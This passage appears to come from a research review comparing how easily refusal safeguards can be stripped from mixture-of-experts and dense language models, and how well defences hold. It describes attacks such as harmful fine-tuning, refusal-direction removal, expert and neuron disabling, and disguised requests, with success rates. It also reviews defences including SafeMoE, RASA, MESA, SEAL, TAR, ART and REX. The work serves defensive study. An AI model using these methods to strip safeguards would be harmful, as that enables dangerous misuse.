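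Comparing a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with only one dense model could decide the result in advance, because the conclusion about architecture depends on which dense model is chosen. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that, after fine-tuning, the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B predicted held-out text about as well as a dense model with 8.5 billion parameters would. That is well above the 3.3 billion parameters Qwen3-30B-A3B uses per token and well below its total. In Hadetskyi and colleagues' study, the same model was less susceptible than the dense Qwen3-8B, more susceptible than Qwen3-14B and in the same group as Qwen3-32B.

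Building such a set is feasible at small scale. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) compared MoE models with dense models of 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters while holding training resources equal.

Researchers would then attack each model with the best method for its type, within fixed limits on computing time, examples and attempts. They should also attack the MoE model with the general methods that work on dense models, to show whether targeting its experts strips its safeguards with fewer resources. Hossain and colleagues' test could serve as a template because it limits the loss of utility and gives every combination of model and attack the same number of attempts. All the models they name are dense, so the comparison would still need MoE models.

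The scoring should use a strict measure of harmful answers, such as Zhang and colleagues', and the utility tests should include long tasks as well as multiple-choice questions.

A test of architecture would need several attacks, repeated runs and more than one set of requests, and preferably several separately trained models of each design. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared older and newer releases in five pairs of models, with the same nominal budget for each attack. After one class of attack, the newer models kept between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than the older ones. After another method, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. In one pair, the result reversed when Young left out a set of requests for malicious code.

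Modularity would be the likely cause if the MoE model took less effort to strip than both dense models, but the number of parameters could explain the difference if it took less effort than only one of them.

A cheaper test could use models that already exist. The Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 generations each include a dense model with 27 billion parameters and an MoE model with 35 billion, of which it uses about 3 billion per token. On the harder security tasks in the study of local agents, the dense and MoE models each completed 1 of 12 runs in the 3.5 generation and 4 of 12 in the 3.6 generation. Attacking both pairs would therefore compare models of similar total size and apparently similar ability. However, Alibaba may have given the two designs different safety training, so architecture might not explain a gap between them.

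## Safeguards trained to survive changes to the weights

Premise 4 is that available defences do not close the gap between MoE and dense models. Comparisons so far have not established that this gap exists, but an attacker does have more to change in an MoE model, such as the router's choices or whole experts. Some research groups have tried to protect these parts, while others have tried to make refusal durable in any architecture.

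### Who controls the training

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service keeps the weights and trains the model on examples that customers upload, so it can screen the examples, change the training procedure and repair the model before anyone uses it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it alone or edit the weights without any training, and can keep trying until a method removes the safeguards.

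Hossain and colleagues sort defences by whether a developer applies them before release, during fine-tuning or afterwards. Only a defence applied before release protects open weights, because nobody can make a downloader use the other two kinds.

They also distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer weakens a model's refusals while adapting it to harmless work. That developer has good reason to use a safer fine-tuning method, so such a method can reduce accidents with open-weight models even though it does nothing to stop an attacker.

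### Holding the routes still

Kim and colleagues designed their defence, SafeMoE, for fine-tuning services. They found that as fine-tuning proceeds, the router's choices for harmful requests drift away from the original model's, even when the training data is harmless. In three MoE models, this drift and the share of unsafe answers rose together.

SafeMoE adds a penalty for the drift to the ordinary training loss:

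$$L(w) = L_{\text{task}}(w) + \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p^{(l)}_{w_0}(x)\,\big\|\,p^{(l)}_{w}(x)\right)\right]$$

Here $w_0$ is the original model, $w$ is the model in training, and $p^{(l)}(x)$ is the set of weights that the router in layer $l$ gives the experts at the end of a harmful request $x$. Before training, the service records the original routing for 100 harmful requests. It then trains on the customer's data, pausing at intervals to move the routing for those requests back towards the original. This adds about 2% to the training time.

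The team first fine-tuned three smaller models on 5,000 ordinary examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. Without a defence, 37% to 72% of the models' answers to harmful requests were unsafe. With SafeMoE, 0% to 17% were unsafe, and accuracy on the customer's task fell by at most 1 point. Adding safe examples to the training data, a method that works with any architecture, left 8% to 46% unsafe. The team then fine-tuned five larger models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4 Scout, on harmful examples alone. In these models, SafeMoE cut the unsafe share from 67–84% to 2–8%.

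SafeMoE also worked when fine-tuning could change every weight in OLMoE, including the experts' weights. Kim and colleagues see this as confirmation that routing is central to safety. But the router computes its scores from a token's vector, and the penalty can adjust any weight that affects that vector. Keeping the scores stable may therefore preserve much of how the model represents a harmful request, as well as which experts process it. This would fit the evidence that routing depends mostly on content.

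None of this protects published weights, because SafeMoE applies its penalty during training, and an attacker who runs the training can leave the penalty out.

### Safety training that goes around the problem

A mixture-of-experts model can learn to refuse a request by changing what its experts compute or which experts its router picks. If only the routing changes, the experts that helped produce the harmful answer stay the same, and a reworded request may still reach them. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls changing only the routing an alignment shortcut.

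To test for it, they gave OLMoE ordinary safety training in which every weight could change. They used three kinds of harmful request, each disguised to get past refusal. The training raised the share of harmless answers from 10–47%, depending on the disguise, to 99–100%. They then made the trained model process each request along the routes that the original model had used. The share fell to 54–61%, a loss of 51–73% of the improvement.

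Their own method, RASA, held up much better in the same test, falling from 100% to 94–96%. However, ordinary training had moved the routing five to nine times as far as RASA had, so restoring the old routes disturbed the ordinary model more. A fairer test would also have forced the ordinary model onto other routes that differed by the same amount. The team considered some experts unsafe, but after ordinary training the model still used them 82% to 85% as often as before. Rerouting probably explains part of what safety training achieves in OLMoE, but how much is uncertain.

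RASA starts with pairs of requests that have the same harmful purpose. The model refuses the plain version and answers the disguised one. RASA finds the experts that the disguised versions activate more than the plain ones, freezes the router, and trains only those experts to refuse. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to treat a disguised request like its plain version, and it alternates between these two stages.

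After training on all three disguises, OLMoE gave harmless answers to 98–100% of the disguised requests and Qwen3-30B-A3B to all of them, up from 4–9%. Scores on general tests mostly held steady. The models also refused more innocent questions that sound sensitive. In Qwen3, these refusals rose from 5% to 24%, still far below the 50–97% reported for ordinary safety training.

The protection was often narrow. After training against one disguise, Qwen3 gave harmless answers to between 0% and 50% of requests that used another. But RASA did well against an attack that used the model's weights to search for prompts that avoided the repaired experts. This attack succeeded 12% of the time against RASA, 60% against ordinary safety training and 85% against the original OLMoE.

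All of these attackers change only the prompt, which is the kind of attack RASA is meant to stop. One experiment suggests that changing the weights could undo much of the repair. When the team put the original parameters back into the repaired experts, the share of harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen experts left it at 92%.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the experts they selected are necessary for the repair. That result was almost guaranteed, because RASA had trained only selected experts and most of the random ones had little or nothing to undo. The test shows where RASA's repair is, but not where refusal was before it. It also shows that a defence meant to address the concentration of safety in a few experts can itself be concentrated, in this case in 10–15% of each layer's experts by the team's account.

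It is also unclear what distinguishes these experts. In OLMoE, 86–96% of the experts RASA selected were in the first four of 16 layers. But Kim and colleagues found, in the same model family, that protecting the routing in only the upper eight layers was about as effective as protecting it in all of them. RASA may be finding experts that respond to unusual wording early in the network, which would make them useful for catching disguised requests even if they aren't the source of harmful answers.

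### Spreading safety over more experts

*MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the weak point itself by giving more experts a part in refusing. The method counts how often the router uses each expert on a mixture of safety-related and general text, then assigns each expert a penalty for taking on safety work. The penalty is high for the most used experts, because they have little left to gain, and for the least used, because retraining them damages general abilities. It is lowest for experts in the upper middle of the ranking by use.

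MESA trains the chosen experts to answer safely and trains the router towards a new target $\pi^*$ for each request $x$:

$$\pi^*(x) = \arg\min_{\pi}\;\Big(\sum_i \pi_i C_i + \epsilon\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}}(x)\right)\Big)$$

Here $C_i$ is the cost of expert $i$, $P_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the original routing, and $\epsilon$ sets how closely the target follows that routing. The solution gives each expert a weight proportional to $P_{\text{ref},i}\,e^{-C_i/\epsilon}$. Suppose the original router gave expert A a weight of 0.8 and expert B 0.2, and that A's cost is higher by $\epsilon$. The new weights are about 0.6 and 0.4, so some of the work moves to B while A stays in use. For ordinary requests, MESA sets every cost to zero, so the solution is the original routing.

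In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MESA raised the share of safe answers to a large set of disguised requests from 43.4% to 90.9%, while ordinary safety fine-tuning raised it to 77.7%. The two methods differed more in school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 56.0% to 66.1% with MESA but fell to 16.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, MESA raised the safe share from 75.3% to 97.7% and left mathematics accuracy almost unchanged. A method designed without regard to architecture raised the safe share to 98.6% but lowered mathematics accuracy by 3 points.

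Sun and colleagues also ran two tests that go beyond prompts. In the first, they disabled either random experts or the five or ten experts most active on harmful requests, and the MESA models stayed safer than the originals in most cases. The second was Jiang and colleagues' attack, which searches for a harmful route separately for each question. It never succeeded against DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whether the model had been trained with MESA or with ordinary safety fine-tuning. Against this attack, spreading safety over chosen experts therefore had no measurable advantage over training the whole model, though MESA had the advantage of preserving utility.

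The evidence that MESA spreads refusal is also indirect. The team shows that the experts most active on harmful requests changed after training, but this is an association and does not show how many experts the new model needs in order to refuse. Disabling ten experts is a mild test compared with the attacks that removed most refusals from other MoE models. The main experiments include neither harmful fine-tuning nor removal of a refusal direction.

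### Strengthening the experts that always run

Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, put the safeguard in the shared experts, which run whatever the router does. They train a small addition to these experts, equal to at most 0.25% of the model's parameters, on about 41,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The router and the routed experts stay as they were. (An unrelated method from 2025 has the same name.)

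SEAL fits the open-weight threat model better than the other three, because a developer can merge the addition into the weights before release. Meng and colleagues also tested it against people who change those weights. The table gives attack success rates without and with SEAL:

| Model | After harmful fine-tuning | Neurons disabled in both kinds of expert | Neurons disabled, requests disguised |
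|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 86.9% → 74.3% | 26.3% → 17.7% | 54.1% → 49.8% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 94.1% → 86.5% | 73.7% → 18.2% | 89.6% → 53.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 77.8% → 48.9% | 40.8% → 21.5% | 58.7% → 56.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 53.2% → 47.1% | 7.5% → 13.6% | 39.1% → 49.2% |

After fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, every protected model still answered about half or more of the harmful requests. SEAL++, a variant that tries to preserve the neurons that already contribute to safety, lowered that share to 33.8% for Qwen3.5 but did worse than plain SEAL on GLM. The fine-tuning attack used one fixed recipe, and an attacker who tried several might do better against every protected model.

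The results for disabled neurons look stronger, especially in DeepSeek-MoE, but the attack was weak. In the unprotected Qwen1.5-MoE, it barely changed the attack success rate, which went from 27.5% to 26.3%. Wu and colleagues reached 57.8% in that model by disabling neurons in both kinds of expert. The two teams used different requests and judges, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but SEAL has not yet been tested against an attack as effective as theirs.

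SEAL made Qwen3.5 more vulnerable to attacks that disable neurons in its routed experts. Meng and colleagues note that the model's shared expert is only about a tenth as wide as the one in Qwen1.5-MoE, and suggest that most of its refusal depends on the routed experts. Strengthening the shared expert may have disrupted the routing that supported them. A developer would therefore need to find out which experts a model's refusal depends on before choosing this defence.

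Training routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE lowered the attack success rate for plain harmful requests only from 27.5% to 22.2%, while training the shared expert with the same number of trainable parameters lowered it to 13.1%. Training both lowered the success rate under the neuron attack to 4.8%, but protected less against disguised requests than training the shared expert alone.

SEAL in effect moves part of the safeguard out of the modular part of the network. This can protect against rerouting, but it leaves the safeguard exposed to attacks that already work on dense models.

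### Training against a simulated attacker

A more general approach is to attack the model during its safety training. The best-known example is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2025. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes how it works.

TAR has an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop takes the current weights $\theta$ and simulates several steps of an attacker's fine-tuning, which gives new weights $a(\theta)$. The outer loop measures how harmful the model with those new weights is, then adjusts the original $\theta$ so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified notation, the objective is

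$$\min_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of simulated attacks. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is high when the attacked model prefers a harmful answer to a refusal. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high when the unattacked model does badly on harmless text or when its internal activity moves far from the original model's. $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_{\text{retain}}$.

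Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests before a simulated attack and 80% after it. Ordinary safety training has almost nothing left to correct because it tries to lower the 2% rate, whereas TAR tries to lower the 80% rate.

TAR can fail because it minimises an average over the attacks in $\mathcal{A}$, whereas a real attacker needs only one change that works and can pick it from outside $\mathcal{A}$ after seeing the weights. A defence that withstands a few simulated steps may also fail after more.

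Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, explain why a good result on the day of release says little about durability. Let $S$ be a model's score on a forbidden subject, $g$ the gradient of the attacker's training loss and $\eta$ the size of one training step. The score then changes by about

$$\Delta S \approx -\eta\,\nabla S\cdot g$$

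Testing a model before release measures $S$, but how fast the model can learn the forbidden subject depends on $\nabla S\cdot g$, which can be large even when $S$ is close to zero.

Their experiment supports this. They applied several unlearning methods to a small Qwen model that had never seen certain facts, then fine-tuned each version on some of those facts. A measure of how readily the model reproduced the facts rose from 0.032 to 0.257 under one method and from 0.112 to 0.326 under another.

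The paper's method identifies the neurons that change most when a copy of the model learns similar material, and pushes them into a range where they barely respond to training. The paper reports more resistance than unlearning methods provide. But in one of its preliminary tests, blocking all learning through the 10% of neurons that seemed most involved reduced the model's gain by only 24%, which shows how easily the model can learn elsewhere in the network.

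### Results under stronger attacks

A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. In attacks by other researchers, the best defences lasted for several hundred steps. Kuo and colleagues cite another 2025 paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by Qi, Wei and colleagues, among the work showing that these defences fail under simple variations in the fine-tuning.

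Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make such tests comparable. They attacked 21 models in nine ways. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one disturbed its internal activity while it ran. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that did not reduce the model's utility beyond a set limit.

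Every model's worst score was above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence. The most effective of these defences, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. It also reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, before any attack, from about 45% to 18%. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from incorrect answers.

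The harmfulness score depends partly on how specific and convincing an answer is, so a less able model tends to score lower. Some of TAR's apparent resistance could therefore be due to lost ability. Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR model and found a similar loss, with accuracy on the easier MMLU falling from 68.0% to 47.4%.

TamperBench also applied seven defences to three 8-billion-parameter models. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect on the other two. Four other defences changed the average by no more than 0.04 in the two models with safety training. The remaining two reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to 7–9%, roughly the level of guessing, and the models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

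Against a much weaker attack, with little training and mostly harmless data, some defences did help. One defence, Booster, cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B after the team tuned its settings. That may be useful against accidents or low-effort attacks. Under the full-strength version of the same attack, neither of the defences the team had tuned brought any model's score below 0.82.

### Simpler changes

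TAR is meant to make harmful fine-tuning fail. Kuo and colleagues asked whether an attacker could skip fine-tuning and use an ability the model already has. They tested TAR and SEAM, a defence meant to make a model lose its general abilities when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. They used two methods simpler than fine-tuning, removing a refusal direction from the weights and starting the model's answer with a few compliant words.

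Supplying the opening words had a modest effect on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Removing a direction had a much larger one. The team tried 96 altered versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. They also chose the most promising single version using separate requests. The attack success rates were:

| Defence | Set of requests | Unaltered | One chosen version | Any of 96 versions |
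|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | BeaverTails | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| SEAM | AdvBench | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| SEAM | HarmBench | 1% | 8% | 93% |
| TAR | BeaverTails | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| TAR | AdvBench | 4% | 30% | 68% |
| TAR | HarmBench | 29% | 40% | 77% |

The column for one version is closer to the usual meaning of stripping because it describes a single changed model that someone could share. In that column, SEAM fails on two of the three sets, while TAR keeps most of its refusals on BeaverTails and loses more on the other two.

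TAR's figures are inconsistent, however. The paper's main results give 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, while the table above gives 68% and 77% for supposedly the same search. In a later comparison using the same base model, removing a direction from a TAR model succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests, compared with 26% here. TAR may offer some resistance to this change, but these results don't establish how much.

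Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each training step, ART removes a refusal direction from a copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that harmful answers become less likely even after the removal. In a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, ART cut the success rate of direction removal from 93% to 49%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from zero to 11%.

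In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the gain was specific to the attack that ART had simulated:

| Training | After harmful fine-tuning | After removing a direction |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART alone did not protect against fine-tuning. The combination helped against both, but an attacker still succeeded on 43% to 67% of requests. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety will require removing the harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusal.

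The models in these experiments, like those Hossain and colleagues name, are dense. TAR's objective doesn't depend on the architecture, so the developer of an MoE model could add disabled experts and altered routes to the simulated attacks. None of the four MoE defences (SafeMoE, RASA, MESA and SEAL) does this. Each protects a particular part of the model, and ART's results suggest that a defence tends to stop the changes its designers anticipated.

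### Whether spreading refusal would help

MESA is designed to make refusal depend less on a few experts. Dense models already use every parameter to process every token, and their safeguards are still easy to remove, so it is unclear how much an MoE developer would gain by spreading refusal across more experts.

Spreading refusal across many experts would help against an attacker who disables experts. Suppose, as before, that the model refuses when the total refusal signal is above 0.3. If four experts contribute 0.25 each, disabling three of them leaves 0.25, so the model stops refusing. If a hundred experts contribute 0.01 each, disabling three leaves 0.97. The attacker would have to disable 70, which would probably make the model much less useful.

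If the experts' contributions to refusal all point in the same direction in the residual stream, erasing that direction removes them all, whether they come from four experts or a hundred. Spreading refusal across more experts would protect against this attack only if their contributions pointed in many different directions, and MESA does not train for that. Fine-tuning can also change all the experts together, and it may need to alter only the first few words of an answer.

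Dense models do not spread refusal perfectly evenly, since Wei and colleagues and the NeuroStrike team removed most of it by disabling a small share of weights or neurons. An MoE model that did spread refusal evenly might therefore resist the removal of individual parts better than today's dense models do. But Wei and colleagues' experiment with freezing the safety-critical weights suggests that fine-tuning would still bypass the refusal.

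Spreading refusal across experts makes attacks aimed at experts take more effort. Once they take more effort than the general methods, an attacker would switch, and spreading refusal further would gain nothing. If the general methods take about as much effort on MoE models as on dense ones, MESA or SEAL can at best make an MoE model as resistant as a dense model, and dense models currently have little resistance.

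Premise 4 is therefore hard to confirm for today's models. Defences fail to preserve refusal in dense models, and the partial results for MoE models do not show that they fail any worse there. To test the premise directly, researchers could give an MoE model and a comparable dense model the same tamper-resistant training, then attack both with general methods and also attack the MoE model through its experts. If the defence held in the dense model and failed in the MoE model only under the attack on experts, the developer would have lost a working safeguard because of the MoE design.

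## Keeping dangerous knowledge in parts that are removed before release

The defences described so far leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to protect its refusal to reveal that knowledge. A developer can also use modularity to remove the knowledge, by concentrating it in a few parts of the network and deleting those parts before publishing the weights.

Disabling experts in a released model can expose knowledge that the model's refusals had hidden, but it cannot restore knowledge held in experts that the developer deleted before release. An attacker would have to teach the model the subject again, which requires text that the release does not include.

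The developer gains this advantage only if the deleted parts held most of the dangerous knowledge and nobody else has a copy of the complete model. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary training mixes different subjects in the same experts, so it does not meet the first condition. A developer therefore has to control where the model stores what it learns.

### Masked gradients

For each piece of text, training computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's prediction error, or loss. Normally, every weight can then change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed masking parts of the gradient so that a developer can decide which text changes which weights. In simplified form, text $x$ changes weight $\theta_j$ as follows:

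$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

$L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The mask $m_j(x)$ is 1 if the text may change the weight and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model's skill at virology is the sum of two weights, $a$ and $b$, that start at 0, and training on a virology passage normally raises both by 0.1. After ten passages both weights are 1, and deleting $b$ removes half the skill. If the mask blocks changes to $a$, only $b$ grows, and deleting it removes everything the model learned from those passages.

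Cloud and colleagues tried this on a small model trained on children's stories, treating stories that mentioned forests or trees as the knowledge to remove. When they labelled only some of those stories, deleting the neurons chosen to hold the knowledge removed more of it than filtering out the labelled stories did. When they labelled all of them, filtering was the most robust to retraining.

They attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Once training on labelled text has made certain neurons useful for a subject, those neurons also help predict unlabelled text on that subject. The rest of the network then has less error to correct, so it learns less about the subject.

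The method was crude at larger scale. In a model with 700 million parameters, the team masked gradients on 20 words and word fragments related to virology. Deleting the chosen neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on biology text and 1.94 on general text. After brief retraining on general text and two biology passages, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text but only 0.03 above it on general text, so some of the removal was selective.

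Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the idea into a method called selective gradient masking. They set aside a few attention heads and neurons in each layer for the target subject. Training on text labelled as being on that subject changes only those parts. The model trains on some of the general text with those parts switched off, so it learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network as usual.

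To measure how much knowledge escapes into the rest of the network, they trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories and removed its Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{0.965}{144} \approx 0.7\%$$

With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns from any text the filter misses. With removable parts, leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but even the largest is tiny compared with the models companies release.

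GRAM, the method from Roland and colleagues that adds modules to a dense network, makes removal simpler still. If $E_1$ is the network's ordinary feed-forward part and the other $E_i$ are the added modules, the layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

This resembles the output of an MoE layer, except that the developer, rather than a router, sets each $m_i$ to 0 or 1. Training on a virology passage always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the rest of the network. General text sometimes also passes through a randomly chosen module, so that the network works with or without that module.

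Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run gives 16 possible versions, from all four modules to none. When the labels were complete, removing modules worked about as well as training separate models on filtered data. This held in further tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters.

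When half the text had no label, GRAM did better than filtering. Its loss on the removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while filtering's matched that of one 85% of the way through. The team suggests deleting modules before an open-weight release, but has not tested whether later training, such as instruction or refusal training, would weaken the separation.

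### Moving knowledge in a finished model

These methods shape a network during pretraining, so they can't help a developer whose model has already finished it. Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory designed REX (Relocating into Removable Experts) for MoE models that are already pretrained.

REX begins by adding eight experts to every layer. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers with 256 routed experts each, this adds 320 experts. Each is a copy of an existing expert that the router uses more for hazardous text than for general text. REX also weakens the originals so that they compete less for hazardous text.

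The model is then trained with masked gradients, so that hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the original ones. The new experts are switched off while the model processes general text. Both kinds of text update the router, while attention, the shared experts and the other common parts stay frozen. Since the original experts are no longer trained on hazardous subjects, their knowledge of them should fade.

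Two additional losses train the router. Let $\bar z$ be the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts. The first loss penalises the router when that share is too low on hazardous text or too high on general text:

$$L_{\text{mass}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_h \max(0,\ \tau_h - \bar z) & \text{for hazardous text}\\[2pt] \lambda_s \max(0,\ \bar z - \tau_s) & \text{for general text}\end{cases}$$

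Here $\tau_h$ is the lowest acceptable share for hazardous text, $\tau_s$ the highest for general text, and the two $\lambda$ values set the strength of the penalties.

A low share is not enough to keep the new experts out of general text, because the router could still select one and give it little weight. If the layer uses $K$ experts per token, let $s_K$ be the score of the $K$-th best original expert and $h_{\max}$ the best score of any new expert. For general text, REX also adds

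$$L_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{\max}))\big]$$

which pushes every new expert's score below the cut-off by a margin $\delta$. Deleting the new experts then changes little for general text, since the router would not have chosen them. On hazardous biology text, the new experts' share of the routing weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76% across three models.

The developer then excises (deletes) the new experts and the parts of the router that score them. Some hazardous knowledge remains, so REX finishes with a light cleanup using RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), an existing method that pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards a random direction.

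The developer can keep the deleted experts and restore them in a full version for authorised users. Jin and colleagues compared Qwen3.5 with and without the experts on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored 80.8% with them and 32.4% without them, while guessing scores 25%. Its MMLU score fell only from 80.1% to 77.2%.

In another model, Intern-S2, the effect depended on which experts were deleted. Deleting the new experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9% on average.

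The small MMLU loss from excision understates the total loss, because moving the knowledge and cleaning up had already weakened the model somewhat. The original Qwen3.5 scored 82.4%, 5.2 points higher than the excised model. Most of the loss was in the ten biology and health subjects, where accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.9%. In the other subjects, it fell from 81.7% to 79.0%.

### What lasts after fine-tuning

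The main claim for REX is that its effect survives further training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, with the life-science material removed. Qwen3.5's score on WMDP-Bio rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX. It rose from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone, which was the strongest of the nine unlearning methods on this model before fine-tuning.

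However, REX reached 42.8% with the removable experts attached during fine-tuning. The developer put them back, trained the complete model, and then deleted them again. A downloader does not have those experts and can train only what is left. The same paper includes that case, along with versions that leave out other steps. These are the WMDP-Bio scores:

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
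|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Experts removed, no cleanup | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Cleanup alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Experts removed, then cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Cleanup alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Experts removed, cleanup, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the experts attached, then removal | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

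When the team fine-tuned the excised Qwen3.5 directly, its score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, almost exactly its level before the cleanup. The same happened with Intern-S2. In these two models, ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup but not the effect of removing the experts. Gemma kept more of the cleanup's effect.

The architecture's more lasting contribution is that, after fine-tuning, each model scored about 16 points lower with the removal than without it. That is a real advantage over unlearning alone, but Qwen3.5 still scored 63%. The final version, which scores 42.8%, might resist fine-tuning better than the excised model did before post-training. But it relies on the same cleanup, so a downloader's fine-tuning could well raise its score too.

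Leakage into the common parts of the network probably explains much of what remains. REX never changes attention or the shared experts while it moves knowledge, so anything stored there stays. In Qwen3.5, removing the experts without the cleanup eliminated about 35% of the original model's score above guessing:

$$\frac{83.2 - 62.9}{83.2 - 25} \approx 0.35$$

The figure for Gemma was 16%. Gradient routing avoids some of this problem by confining knowledge as the model first learns it, which is easier than moving it afterwards.

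This kind of protection does not require an MoE model, since GRAM and selective gradient masking both work in dense networks. An MoE design is convenient, though, because its experts are ready-made units that a developer can add to a finished model and delete.

### How much relearning it takes

Filtering the training data needs no special modules, so it is a useful comparison. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, and the models' scores on questions about biological threats did not rise. The same fine-tuning quickly disabled a safeguard added after pretraining.

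They then trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of biology text related to the removed subjects. The models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. A determined attack on REX would also use material on the removed subject. Jin and colleagues instead used ordinary instructions with the life sciences taken out, so their results show what might happen by accident more than what an attacker could achieve.

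Other studies have measured how much text a model trained on filtered data needs to match one trained on unfiltered data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on text with medical documents removed. They also tested strengthening the filtering by taking a step, at regular intervals during pretraining, that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

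| Study | Model size | Test of recovery | Filtering | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Loss on biology articles | 85–92 million tokens | Selective masking: 92 million; RMU: 13 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens | DETER: 2.09 million; filtering plus RMU: 0.15 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Answers to questions on biological threats | Resisted about 305 million tokens | Earlier safeguards: less than a tenth as long |

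The figures for how much text it takes to undo filtering differ by a factor of several hundred or more. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, while 300 million would fill thousands of books. The difference is probably largely due to what the tests measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, whereas answering specialist questions requires facts. The filters, subjects and models also differed, so none of these figures applies to filtering in general.

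*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found that filtering out whole documents had a modest advantage over unlearning. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, relearning took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after filtering out individual tokens. The choice of filtering method can therefore matter more than the choice between filtering and unlearning.

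Computing time is a weak barrier in all these cases. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and they acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP Benchmark reports spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which contain relatively harmless material. Dangerous text might cost more, but nobody has established how much an attacker would need. An attacker can strip trained refusal without such text, so the need for it is the main advantage of removing the knowledge instead.

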